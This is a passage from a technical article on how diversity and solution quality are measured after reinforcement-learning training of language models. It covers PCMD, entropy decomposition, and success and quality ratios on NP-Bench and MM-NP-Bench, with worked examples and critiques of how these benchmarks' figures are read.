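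Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, provide such a comparison on questions that a model answers by writing a database query. Two of their trained models had nearly the same pass@128, 74.8% and 73.7%, but one produced 9.1 distinct correct strategies per question and the other 6.2. They estimate both quantities from $n$ samples, of which $n_+$ are correct, by averaging over every possible subset of size $k$:

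$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-n_+}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{distinct@}k} = \sum_c\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-n_c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

To check whether the solutions after training are ones the model had before, which neither a count nor PCMD shows, Moussa and colleagues measure retention, the share of the original model's observed strategies that the trained model still produces. Even an unchanged model would score below 100%, because a second sample would miss some strategies by chance. For example, a strategy with a probability of 1% appears in only about 72% of samples of 128 answers.

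Other measures combine accuracy and variety in a single number. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that variety is of little use without quality, and counts only the valid outputs that differ in meaning. On 108 open-ended programming tasks, models trained on human preferences scored higher on this measure than models without such training. They did so because they produced many more valid programs, even though those programs were less varied.

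In the worked example, too, the probability that two sampled answers are both correct and different, $P^2 \times \text{PCMD}$, rises from 0.0075 to 0.17 during the collapse. A combined score like this is useful for choosing a model to use, but showing that training made the correct answers less varied requires PCMD or a similar measure.

Another problem with the pairwise formula that Shypula and colleagues print for programs is that it counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that always attempts the same program but gets it wrong half the time would therefore score about 0.5. Their formula for stories avoids this because it gives credit only to pairs in which both texts are good.

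### Which problems enter the average

PCMD is undefined if a model never solves a problem, because there are no correct answers to divide among modes. It also can't be computed from a sample with only one correct answer, because there is no pair to compare. A PCMD of zero is different, since it requires at least two correct answers, all in the same mode. In the example, only 19% of samples of eight answers contain at least two correct ones before training, but nearly all do afterwards.

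The set of problems included in the average can therefore change during training. Suppose half the problems in a test are easy, with a PCMD of 0.8, and half are hard, with a PCMD of 0.2. The untrained model gets two correct answers only on the easy problems, so its average is 0.8. The trained model gets two on every problem, so its average is 0.5. This looks like a large loss of variety, though no problem's PCMD has changed. If the hard problems had the higher PCMD, the same effect could hide a real loss.

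d'Aliberti and colleagues require at least 20 eligible problems for each model in a comparison, but by default they average each model over its own set. In a check on two of their five tasks, they drew 64 new answers per problem and used only problems on which both models had at least two correct answers. PCMD still fell after training with Dr. GRPO in all six combinations of model and task, so the changing set of problems doesn't explain the decline there.

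Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, also match the number of correct answers. They compared two trained models on the 441 MATH-500 problems that each model answered correctly at least eight times out of 32. They repeatedly drew eight correct answers per model and counted the strategies. In the worked example, eight correct answers contain 3.60 modes on average before training and 1.71 afterwards, so matching reveals the narrowing that distinct@8 missed.

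A test restricted to problems that both models solve excludes those on which accuracy changed most. Its results may not hold for problems that a model has only just learned to solve.

### Reward and KL curves

Engineers usually watch the mean reward during training. When rewards are 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is the success rate on the training problems. A finer quality score also fails to show the loss of diversity if it is an average of grades given to each answer separately.

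In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) argues that during mode collapse, reward improves and each output looks good by itself. Bajaj does not test this with a new experiment, but cites a study of deployed systems in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

The KL divergence from the starting model responds to changes in the shares, but it also responds to learning. If all wrong answers count as one outcome, the reverse KL in the worked example is 1.99 after learning without narrowing and 2.90 after the collapse. A value of 2.90 alone doesn't show how much of the divergence comes from better accuracy.

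### What entropy mixes together

Training software also often logs token entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over the tokens of its answers. Adding the same predictable opening to every answer lowers this average without removing any solution.

Yu and colleagues found no stable relation between token entropy and accuracy. The algorithm GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the 7B model solved 71.0% of MATH-500 when always choosing the most likely token, compared with 71.8% after GRPO. GTPO also kept the smallest share of the original effective number of modes at both model sizes. These shares are hard to interpret without the starting number, because a model that starts with 1.2 effective modes keeps 83% of that number even after collapsing completely to one.

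They propose dividing the uncertainty into parts. The exact division applies to the entropy of whole answers. Leaving aside correct results reached by invalid reasoning, which they treat separately, it is

$$H(Y) = h(P) + (1-P)\,H_{\text{wrong}} + P\,\big(H_{\text{modes}} + H_{\text{wording}}\big)$$

Here $h(P)$ is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct, $H_{\text{wrong}}$ is the variety among wrong answers, $H_{\text{modes}}$ is the variety among solution modes, and $H_{\text{wording}}$ is the average variety of wordings within a mode.

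The worked example shows how the total can mislead. Suppose that there are 1,000 equally likely wrong answers and ten equally likely wordings of each solution, except that the collapsed model uses 26 wordings. The columns give the four parts of the sum, in natural logarithms:

| | Right or wrong | Wrong answers | Solution modes | Wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.33 | 6.22 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 6.91 |
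| Learning without narrowing | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.32 | 2.19 | 4.05 |
| Collapse with freer wording | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3.10 | 4.05 |

The two trained models have the same total entropy, though one uses four solutions evenly and the other nearly always uses one. Most of the fall from 6.91 comes from the removal of wrong answers. During the collapse, $H_{\text{modes}}$ falls from 1.39 to 0.43, but the column for solution modes rises because the formula multiplies $H_{\text{modes}}$ by the probability of success, which also rises.

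The auxiliary objective that Fu and colleagues call effective entropy has the same property. It leaves out the variety among wrong answers but keeps the probability of success as a factor. For the four modes in the example, it rises from 0.37 to 0.46 during the collapse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it combines accuracy with variety, so they count strategies separately.

Yu and colleagues averaged token entropy separately for correct and wrong answers. Wrong answers had higher entropy in all 12 trained models. This was still true when they compared only questions with at least eight answers of each kind, though the difference was statistically clear in only 10 of the models. A model can therefore lose token entropy just by making fewer mistakes. To track the solution modes, they sampled answers to a fixed set of 200 prompts before training and at four later points. They did not measure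 the wording term, so their experiments don't show how much of the change in entropy came from more uniform phrasing.

### Deciding that two answers differ

PCMD and the counts need a rule for sorting answers into modes, and the rules that take the least compute compare text. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares two correct answers by computing the share of their pairs of neighbouring words that appear in only one of them.

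By this measure, 6 × 9 ÷ 3 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 are 86% different, although they belong to the same mode. Two fifty-word answers that give different colourings are only about 8% different if the colourings differ at a single point. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* therefore claims only that the wording varied, not that the reasoning did.

Another text measure, distinct-n, is the share of a text's word sequences of length $n$ that are unique. Computed on each answer separately, it measures repetition within that answer, so eight identical answers can all get the maximum score. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026), a search method generally beat its baseline even though it scored lower on this kind of diversity. The paper suggests that the measure captures surface variation that has little to do with correctness.

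A second model can instead judge whether two answers use the same idea. This works for written-out mathematics, but it takes extra compute and the judge makes mistakes. Shypula and colleagues note that few studies had tested how reliably language models judge diversity. In a related method, Fu and colleagues remove the final answers, use a language model to convert the reasoning into numerical vectors, and group similar vectors. Two annotators labelled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones, and agreed well beyond chance (kappa of 0.82). On held-out pairs, the automatic grouping had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84.

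Errors of that size matter most near collapse. If a method wrongly separates 16% of the pairs that share a strategy, a completely collapsed model gets a PCMD of 0.16, close to the 0.19 in the worked example. Comparisons between two models are more reliable than absolute values if the method makes similar errors on both.

An executable check can replace the judge. In ModeBench, the program that verifies an answer also returns its mode, so wording has no effect and the same answer always gets the same label. Shypula and colleagues run programs on a set of test inputs and treat two as equivalent if all their outputs match. This understates diversity when programs differ only on untested inputs. It also groups together different methods that reach the same result, so all correct sorting programs would count as one mode. Moussa and colleagues instead compare the structure of database queries,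 so a query that joins two tables and one that uses a nested search count as different even when both return the same data.

Even an exact check depends on which solutions the researcher counts as different. Two colourings that differ only by swapping red and blue could reasonably count as one solution or two. d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated some of their analyses with broader modes that merged such cases. Most of the benefits they had found for their training method remained, but the results on the Python task depended more on how modes were defined.

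## How are success rate and quality ratio computed?

Sorting answers into modes is impractical when a problem has too many correct answers to list. For example, there are astronomically many valid delivery routes through fifty towns, most of them poor. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li and colleagues therefore look for narrowing in a model's answers by measuring their quality. They report the success rate (SR), which counts an answer as correct if it satisfies all the problem's constraints, and the quality ratio (QR), which compares the answers with those of a conventional solver.

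### Why optimisation problems suit the purpose

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to its start. The starting city and the direction of travel don't change a tour's length, so $n$ cities have $(n-1)!/2$ distinct tours. For 20 cities that is 19!/2, or about $6 \times 10^{16}$. *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, but this is 20!, the number of orderings, which counts every tour 40 times.

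If a road connects every pair of cities, all of these tours are valid. A program can quickly check that a tour visits each city once and add up the distances. Confirming that no shorter tour exists is much harder. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm always finds the best solution to such problems in polynomial time.

A model can therefore learn to produce valid tours long before it finds good ones, and researchers can measure validity and quality separately. A mathematics problem with one numerical answer doesn't allow this, because an incorrect answer has no quality to measure.

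NP-hardness describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so ordinary software can solve some small instances easily. For example, exact solvers routinely find the shortest tour of 50 cities. The benchmarks below mostly use faster approximate methods, which affects what their scores mean.

### NP-Bench and MM-NP-Bench

NP-Bench, a set of optimisation problems written as text, comes from *NP-Engine* by Li, Fang and colleagues (2025). It has ten tasks with 100 test instances each. They include packing a knapsack, scheduling meetings and planning tours of 45 to 55 cities. Three programs support each task:

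- The generator creates new instances of a chosen size and difficulty.
- The verifier checks whether an answer satisfies the constraints and computes its objective value, such as the length of a tour.
- The heuristic solver produces a good solution to the same instance, and the objective value of that solution is the reference value.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* introduced MM-NP-Bench in May 2026, which also shows each problem as a picture to test models that read images. Like NP-Bench, it has ten tasks and 1,000 test instances, with two tasks in each of five categories. It shares only five tasks with NP-Bench, which Li and colleagues say it extends, so scores on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable.

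### From a tour to a score

Let $v_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is valid and 0 if it isn't, $V_i$ the objective value of the answer and $V_i^{\text{ref}}$ the reference value. The ratio for a valid answer is

$$q_i = \frac{V_i}{V_i^{\text{ref}}} \ \text{(maximisation)}, \qquad q_i = \frac{V_i^{\text{ref}}}{V_i} \ \text{(minimisation)}$$

so a higher ratio is better in both cases. Over $N$ answers,

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i, \qquad \text{QR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i\,q_i$$

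*NP-Engine* uses the name "Average Ratio" for the same quantity as QR. Researchers can also use the ratio as a training reward.

A four-city problem from *NP-Engine* is small enough to work through by hand. These are the distances:

| | City 1 | City 2 | City 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City 0 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| City 1 | – | 35 | 25 |
| City 2 | – | – | 30 |

The solver first builds a starting tour, for example by always going to the nearest unvisited city. From city 3 it goes to 0, then 1, then 2, and back to 3, a total of 20 + 10 + 35 + 30 = 95. The solver then improves the tour with 2-opt, which removes two links and reconnects the pieces in the other possible way. Here it replaces links 3–0 and 1–2, with a total length of 55, with links 3–1 and 0–2, with a total length of 40, which shortens the tour to 80. No further exchange shortens it, so 80 becomes the reference value. Only three distinct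 tours exist, with lengths of 80, 95 and 95, so the solver has found the best one.

Suppose that a model gives four answers to this problem:

| Answer | Valid? | Length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 | yes | 80 | 80/80 = 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 0 | yes | 95 | 80/95 = 0.84 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3, 0 | yes | 95 | 80/95 = 0.84 |
| 0, 1, 3, 0 | no, city 2 is missing | 55 | counts as 0 |

The success rate is 3/4 = 75%, and the quality ratio is (1 + 0.84 + 0.84 + 0)/4 = 0.67. The validity check has to come first. Otherwise, the last answer would get the best score of the four, 80/55, because its length of 55 is shorter than any real tour. Similarly, the verifiers in MM-NP-Bench require the whole tour because a model that only had to state a length could invent one.

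### Conditional quality

Because invalid answers count as zero, QR depends on the success rate as well as on the quality of the valid answers. Dividing by the success rate gives the mean ratio over valid answers alone, or conditional quality:

$$\text{conditional quality} = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,q_i}{\sum_i v_i} = \frac{\text{QR}}{\text{SR}}$$

In the example it is 0.67/0.75, about 0.89. Conditional quality is undefined if no answer is valid.

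A QR of 0.45 can come from a model whose answers are valid 90% of the time with a conditional quality of 0.5, or from one whose answers are valid half the time with a conditional quality of 0.9. On the MM-NP-Bench tasks of finding substructures in a graph, Google's Gemini-3.0-Flash had an SR of 89.0% and a QR of 51.9%, which gives a conditional quality of 0.58. On the constraint tasks, which include graph colouring, it had an SR of 30.5% and a QR of 28.7%, which gives a conditional quality of 0.94. Its QR was higher on the substructure tasks because far more of its answers were valid, although the valid answers were of lower quality on average.

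Counting invalid answers as zero prevents a model from raising its score by failing on every hard instance. A model can raise its conditional quality this way, because that score covers only valid answers. As with PCMD, the set of problems in the average can also differ between models, so the fairest comparison uses instances that both models solved, together with their success rates.

NP-Bench computes its overall averages by giving its five categories equal weight, although two categories contain one task each, one contains two, and two contain three each. For the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, this gives an overall SR of 29.6%. Weighting the ten tasks equally would give about 22.7%, which is the share of valid answers across the 1,000 instances.

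### How the solver sets the scale

The ratio would be easy to interpret if the reference were always the best possible value, $V^{\text{opt}}$. For a minimisation task, it is really a product of two factors:

$$\frac{V^{\text{ref}}}{V} = \frac{V^{\text{ref}}}{V^{\text{opt}}} \times \frac{V^{\text{opt}}}{V}$$

The first factor is 1 if the solver found the optimum and larger if it didn't. The second factor is the true quality of the model's answer and can't exceed 1. The ratio can therefore exceed 1 against a weak solver but not against an exact one.

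In the four-city problem, a solver that stopped before the 2-opt step would have given a reference length of 95. The best tour would then have a ratio of 95/80 = 1.19, and a tour of length 95 would have a perfect ratio of 1.

The knapsack example in *NP-Engine* contains such an error. The knapsack can hold a total weight of 20, and the four items have weights of 3, 4, 7 and 8 and values of 4, 5, 10 and 11. Li and colleagues present the first, third and fourth items, worth 25 in total, as an optimal choice. But the last three items together weigh 19 and are worth 26. With 25 as the reference value, the better choice would have a ratio of 1.04.

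The solvers in MM-NP-Bench differ greatly in strength:

| Category | Task | Solver | Can an answer beat the reference? | An easy valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Shortest tour of all cities | 2-opt | yes | any order of the cities |
| Path | Hamiltonian cycle | depth-first search or Pósa's method | only if the search misses the best cycle | depends on the definition |
| Covering | Fewest points that touch every link (vertex cover) | 2-approximation | yes | all points |
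| Covering | Fewest points that are next to all others (dominating set) | greedy selection | yes | all points |
| Partition | Split with the least weight across it (minimum cut) | Stoer–Wagner | no | any split |
| Partition | Split with the most weight across it (maximum cut) | greedy local search | yes | any split |
| Substructure | Largest fully linked set (clique) | Bron–Kerbosch | no, if the search finishes | one point |
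| Substructure | Largest set without links (independent set) | greedy selection | yes | one point |
| Constraint | Fewest colours (graph colouring) | DSATUR | yes | a new colour for every point |
| Constraint | Fewest points whose removal breaks all cycles | greedy removal | yes | all points |

Stoer–Wagner always finds the minimum cut. Bron–Kerbosch searches through all the fully linked sets that can't be extended, so it finds the largest one if it runs to the end. DSATUR colours one point at a time. At each step it picks the point whose neighbours already have the largest number of different colours and gives it the first colour still allowed. It doesn't revise earlier choices, so it may use more colours than necessary.

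The solver for vertex cover is weaker still. It picks any link that the chosen points don't yet touch, adds both of its end points, and repeats until no such link remains. The links it picks never share a point, so the smallest cover must contain at least one point from each of them. The solver's cover is therefore at most twice as large as necessary. It can reach that limit when, for example, one central point has links to five others. The solver then chooses the centre and one of its neighbours, although the centre alone is enough. A model that answers with the centre alone gets a ratio of 2.

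Equal ratios on different tasks can therefore reflect very different skill. A ratio of 0.8 for a clique means that the model found a clique four fifths the size of the largest possible one. For a vertex cover, if the solver's cover was twice the minimum size, the same ratio means that the model's cover was 2.5 times the minimum.

The ratio a model can get without skill also varies by problem. On maximum cut, assigning points to two sides at random cuts half of the total weight on average, so a model with no skill can expect a ratio of at least 0.5. On the partition task in NP-Bench, which asks for two equal halves with little weight between them, the conditional quality was 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.53 for GPT-4o and 0.51 for OpenAI's much stronger o3. These results are probably so close because almost any equal split scores about 0.5 on these instances. In graph colouring, giving each of 36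 points its own colour scores only 7/36, or 0.19, if the reference solution uses seven colours.

Such easy answers also affect the success rate. In a colouring problem that Li and colleagues examined, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B began with the maximum number of colours and returned to that safe answer after failing to improve it. Two larger models tried to use fewer colours and broke the rules. On the covering tasks, a valid answer is easy to find because naming every point always works, yet only 4% of GPT-4o's answers were valid. The model may have aimed for a small set and left something uncovered, or misread the picture.

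Both *NP-Engine* and *Forge* describe the ratio as lying between 0 and 1, but their solvers don't guarantee this. In *Forge*, Li and colleagues report an SR of 97.0% and a QR of 97.5% for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on meeting scheduling. QR can exceed SR only if some answers beat the reference. The same happened on the constraint tasks of MM-NP-Bench, where Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking had an SR of 3.0% and a QR of 3.2%. That category has 200 instances, so the model's conditional quality of about 1.07 is an average over only six valid answers.

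### Minimum cut and Hamiltonian cycle

*Beyond Mode Collapse* lists minimum cut among its NP-hard tasks, but the Stoer–Wagner algorithm solves it exactly in polynomial time. The task is still suitable because it has many valid answers of different quality, and its exact reference solution makes the ratio easier to interpret. The partition task in NP-Bench is NP-hard because its two sides must have nearly equal numbers of points.

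If a graph consists of two unconnected parts, its minimum cut has a weight of zero, so the quality ratio for a perfect answer is 0/0. The generator has to avoid such graphs, or the scoring program needs a special rule for them.

The meaning of QR for the Hamiltonian cycle task depends on how the task is defined. A Hamiltonian cycle passes through every point of a graph once and returns to its start. *Beyond Mode Collapse* describes the task as deciding whether such a cycle exists, but elsewhere gives an example in which the task is to find the longest cycle. *NP-Engine* defines the task as finding a cycle with as many points as possible.

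If a valid answer must contain every point, all valid answers have the same value, and QR adds no information beyond SR. If any cycle is valid, QR measures how much of the graph the cycle covers. For example, if a graph has 45 points and the reference cycle contains all of them, a triangle counts as a success with a QR of 3/45, about 0.07. Under this definition, a high success rate doesn't show that a model can find Hamiltonian cycles.

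### Scores of untrained models

These MM-NP-Bench scores, published in May 2026, are for models without reinforcement learning on the benchmark's tasks. The last column divides QR by SR:

| Model | SR | QR | Conditional quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 70.1% | 59.5% | 0.85 |
| o4-mini | 60.2% | 40.5% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking | 46.2% | 28.8% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.1% | 0.46 |
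| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 16.4% | 0.55 |

The last two models have nearly the same success rate, but GPT-4o's valid answers are better on average. Differences of a point or two mean little, because with one answer to each of 1,000 instances, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is about 1.6 points. For a single task with 100 instances, it is about 5 points. The table gives a sense of scale for mid-2026 but doesn't cover models released since then.

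Success rate (SR) and quality ratio (QR) can rank models differently. On the text form of NP-Bench in October 2025, o3 had an SR of 91.5% and a QR of 76.9%, while DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking had a lower SR, 88.8%, but a higher QR, 79.9%.

### Other measures of validity and quality

QR is similar to the approximation ratio, which algorithm theory has long used to bound how far an algorithm's solution can be from the optimum on any instance. The vertex cover method above has an approximation ratio of 2, which is proven for every graph. QR is instead an average over a test set, measured against a solver's solutions, so it doesn't guarantee how good the solution to a new instance will be.

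Researchers in optimisation also report gaps, for which lower is better. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026) reports a feasibility rate, which is the same as SR, and an optimality gap, which is the extra cost divided by the reference cost. A tour of length 95 against a reference of length 80 has a gap of 15/80, about 19%. The gap has no upper limit, so one very long tour can dominate the average, whereas its effect on QR is limited.

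*FrontierCO* (2025) uses the primal gap. In its standard form, this is the difference between the two costs divided by the larger one, which here is 15/95, or about 16%. An invalid answer gets a gap of 1, the worst possible. For minimisation tasks with positive costs, the average primal gap equals 1 − QR as long as no answer beats the reference.

In *HeuriGym* (2025), language models write programs that solve optimisation problems, and the score separates yield, the share of instances with a valid solution, from quality, the mean ratio over the valid ones. These correspond to SR and conditional quality, except that *HeuriGym* caps each ratio at 1, so a solution that beats the expert reference can't make up for a poor one elsewhere. The Quality-Yield Index combines the two as a harmonic mean:

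$$\text{QYI} = \frac{2 \times \text{quality} \times \text{yield}}{\text{quality} + \text{yield}}$$

The leading models of mid-2025 scored about 0.6, compared with 1 for the expert solutions. *Harnessing LLMs with Direction-Scope Control for Combinatorial Solver Refinement* (2026) still uses the index and sets it to zero if no solution is valid. QR multiplies the same two quantities, apart from the cap, so it is lower than the index unless both quantities are 1 or either is zero.

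*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models write fast programs for graphics processors. Its score, $\text{fast}_p$, is the share of tasks for which the model's program is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the standard version. At $p = 0$ it is the share of correct programs, and raising $p$ shows how many of them are also fast. An average like QR doesn't show this distribution, since a model whose answers are all mediocre can have the same QR as one with a mix of excellent and terrible answers.

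A model can have a high success rate and still write slow programs. In *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash produced a correct program for 99.0% of the tasks at the second of three levels, given five attempts at each. The fastest correct programs ran at 0.65 times the speed of the standard version on average, which corresponds to conditional quality.

The four answers to the four-city problem would get these scores:

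| Measure | Treatment of the invalid answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quality ratio | counts as 0 | 0.67 |
| Conditional quality | left out | 0.89 |
| Mean optimality gap of the valid answers | left out | 12.5% |
| Mean primal gap | counts as 1 | 0.33 |
| Quality-Yield Index | lowers the yield | 0.82 |
| Share of answers that are valid and have a ratio above 0.9 | counts as a failure | 25% |

Two of the answers are different tours of length 95. If the model had given one of these tours twice instead, every score in the table would be unchanged.

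## What does high success with low quality prove?

In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li and colleagues argue that a high success rate (SR) with a low quality ratio (QR) is characteristic of mode collapse. They base this on the training reward, which gave a valid answer its quality ratio plus 0.1 for correct formatting, and an invalid answer at most 0.1. A shorter tour therefore always earned a higher reward than a longer one. A policy that kept trying different tours should eventually sample better ones and learn from them, so if its answers stay valid but mediocre, it has presumably stopped exploring.

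Collapse onto a mediocre answer does produce this pattern. Whether the pattern proves collapse depends on what else can produce it.

### The results on NP-Bench

The test of this idea on text problems used Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 training instances. Training ran for 250 iterations with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. Li and colleagues kept these settings the same for every algorithm. They compared GRPO with GPG, a simpler policy-gradient method, and with their own method DMPO, which adds a term to GRPO that favours keeping several high-reward answers. They don't report conditional quality, so the last column below is calculated from their figures:

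| Model on NP-Bench | SR | QR | QR divided by SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.6% | 14.6% | 0.49 |
| GPG | 88.6% | 32.7% | 0.37 |
| GRPO | 83.4% | 40.1% | 0.48 |
| DMPO | 83.3% | 43.9% | 0.53 |

One of the paper's tables instead gives DMPO an SR of 85.3%, which would make its conditional quality 0.51. The lower SR is probably right, since it is the mean of the five category rates, while 85.3% is DMPO's rate on the graph tasks alone.

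Li and colleagues conclude that GPG has "severe mode collapse", but they did not count how many different solutions GPG or any other model produced.

### Four sets of tours

Suppose that the reference tour for a problem has length 100 and that a researcher draws eight answers from each model. Before training, four answers are valid, with lengths of 200, 160, 125 and 110. The other columns show three possible results of training:

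| | Before training | One mediocre tour | Eight different poor tours | One excellent tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of the valid tours | 200, 160, 125, 110 | 160, eight times | 153, 155, 157 and so on up to 167 | 100, eight times |
| SR | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| QR | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Conditional quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Best of the eight | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
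| Distinct valid tours | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

In the second column, the model has collapsed onto a tour that is 60% longer than the reference. SR has doubled and QR has risen from 0.35 to 0.63, even though the model has lost its three other tours, including the two best. The third column has the same SR and QR, but the model gives a different tour every time, so low quality doesn't prove collapse. Low quality isn't necessary for collapse either, since the model in the last column has collapsed completely and has a perfect QR.

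The number of samples decides which model is more useful. Best-of-k quality can be estimated from $n$ answers by averaging the best ratio over all subsets of size $k$. With the ratios sorted from lowest to highest, and invalid answers counted as zero, this average is

$$\widehat{Q}_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, q_{(i)}$$

because the $i$-th lowest ratio is the best in $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ of the subsets. For the first two columns of the example it gives:

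| Answers drawn | Before training | After collapse onto one mediocre tour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.63 |

The collapsed model is better when only one answer will be used, but the original is better when it's possible to sample three answers and keep the shortest tour.

A strong reference solver also lowers QR, but it lowers two models' ratios on the same instance by the same factor, so it can't be the reason the ratios differ.

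### More valid answers or better ones

A gain in QR can come from more valid answers or from better ones. On NP-Bench, GRPO and DMPO have practically the same SR, and DMPO's higher QR comes from better valid answers. Its advantage on MM-NP-Bench, the version with pictures, has a different source:

| Model on MM-NP-Bench | SR | QR | QR divided by SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.6% | 15.7% | 0.43 |
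| GPG | 54.6% | 36.8% | 0.67 |
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% | 0.69 |
| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% | 0.70 |

(The untrained scores in this comparison are higher than the 30.5% and 14.1% that Li and colleagues report elsewhere for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they say they trained.)

DMPO's QR is 12% higher than GRPO's in relative terms. DMPO gave 11% more valid answers, but their average quality was only 1% higher. In three of the five categories, its valid answers were slightly worse than GRPO's. Better exploration may have helped DMPO find valid answers, as Li and colleagues suggest, but their account of collapse predicts a different change.

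GRPO doesn't fit the pattern on this benchmark either. Its conditional quality was higher than the untrained model's in all five categories, reaching 0.98 on the covering tasks and 0.97 on the substructure tasks, close to the solvers' quality. Its main weakness on the covering tasks was that only 18% of its answers were valid.

Two other algorithms in the comparison reward a group of answers for its pass@k, which Li and colleagues describe as a way to encourage diverse responses. One had an SR of 56.0% and a QR of 33.3%, and the other had an SR of 62.7% and a QR of 34.8%. Both solved more problems than GRPO but with lower quality, so by the proposed rule they had collapsed further. However, a wide range of poor answers could also produce these results.

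### What the overall ratio hides

On NP-Bench, the overall conditional quality was 0.49 for the untrained model and 0.48 after GRPO, as if training had taught the model nothing about quality. The categories give a different picture:

| QR divided by SR | Untrained | GPG | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph problems | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Meeting scheduling | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
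| Partition | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Selection | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Tour planning | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

GRPO improved on the untrained model's solution quality in four of the five categories, but its overall quality figure was lower because the mix of valid answers changed. Graph and planning problems, where ratios are low for every model, had about 10% of the weight in the untrained model's overall figure and 44% in GRPO's. A category's figure can fall in the same way if a trained model begins to solve harder instances.

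More than half of GPG's shortfall in QR against GRPO comes from meeting scheduling, a single task with 100 instances. GPG produced 96 valid schedules and GRPO 69, yet GPG's ratios add up to 28.5 and GRPO's to 49.6. GPG's schedules were clearly worse even on the 69 instances that GRPO solved, because its ratios on those can't add up to more than its total of 28.5. The gap therefore can't be explained by GPG solving harder instances.

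GPG may have learned a safe habit, such as scheduling very few meetings. That habit could produce the same schedule every time or many different small ones, and the scores don't show which. On MM-NP-Bench, which has no scheduling task, GPG's conditional quality was close to GRPO's.

### When the model lacks the skill

On the travelling salesman problem, a program that put the cities in random order would have an SR of 100%. For 50 cities spread evenly over a square, its tours would be about 4.6 times as long as the shortest one, which gives a QR of about 0.22. This is an extreme case of high success with low quality, yet the program would almost never repeat a tour.

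Some trained models are not far above that level. In *NP-Engine*, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the travelling salesman problem alone. The share of valid tours rose from 4% to between 97% and 100%, but the average valid tour was about three and a half times as long as the solver's. When they removed the comparison with the solver from the reward, 90% of tours were valid and their conditional quality was 0.28, nearly the same as the 0.28 to 0.29 with it. The model had learned to list every city once, but rewarding shorter tours barely improved their quality, which suggests that it couldn't find a good order. A collapse early in training could have had the same effect.

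On the partition task, the models trained with GPG and GRPO both had an SR of 100% and a QR of 51.8%, about the same as o3, which wasn't trained on the benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking reached a QR of 77.1% with an SR of 98%, so there are much better splits and the solver's standard isn't out of reach. But because o3 scored about as low without the training, the low QR is poor evidence that training narrowed the models' outputs.

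Poor solutions were common before anyone trained language models with reinforcement learning on these tasks. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, cite a result in which GPT-3.5-turbo's tours of 50 cities averaged 133% longer than the best ones. They also note that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet satisfied the constraints only about half the time on problems with fewer than 30 points.

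Their own training began by teaching a 7B model to imitate the answers of specialised solvers. After this stage alone, the model was prone to violating constraints slightly, for example by loading a vehicle a little over its capacity. A second stage then used GRPO, with rewards for both validity and quality. Across seven kinds of problem, the full method reduced the average optimality gap to between 1.03% and 8.20%. The prompts also contained hints, such as the two nearest neighbours of each city, so imitation may not fully explain the results. GRPO was part of a method that gave valid and nearly optimal answers, so using it doesn't necessarily lead to poor ones.

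The same conclusion follows from an earlier GRPO run on NP-Bench itself. The main model in *NP-Engine* also started from Qwen2.5-7B and reached an SR of 93.1% and a QR of 46.6%, both higher than DMPO's. Its training went through the data three times, moved from easy to hard problems and penalised invalid answers more heavily. Because of these differences, the run is a poor test of whether DMPO is better than GRPO, but it does show that GRPO can exceed the QR of 40.1% it reached in the later comparison.

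### One strategy that works well and many that don't

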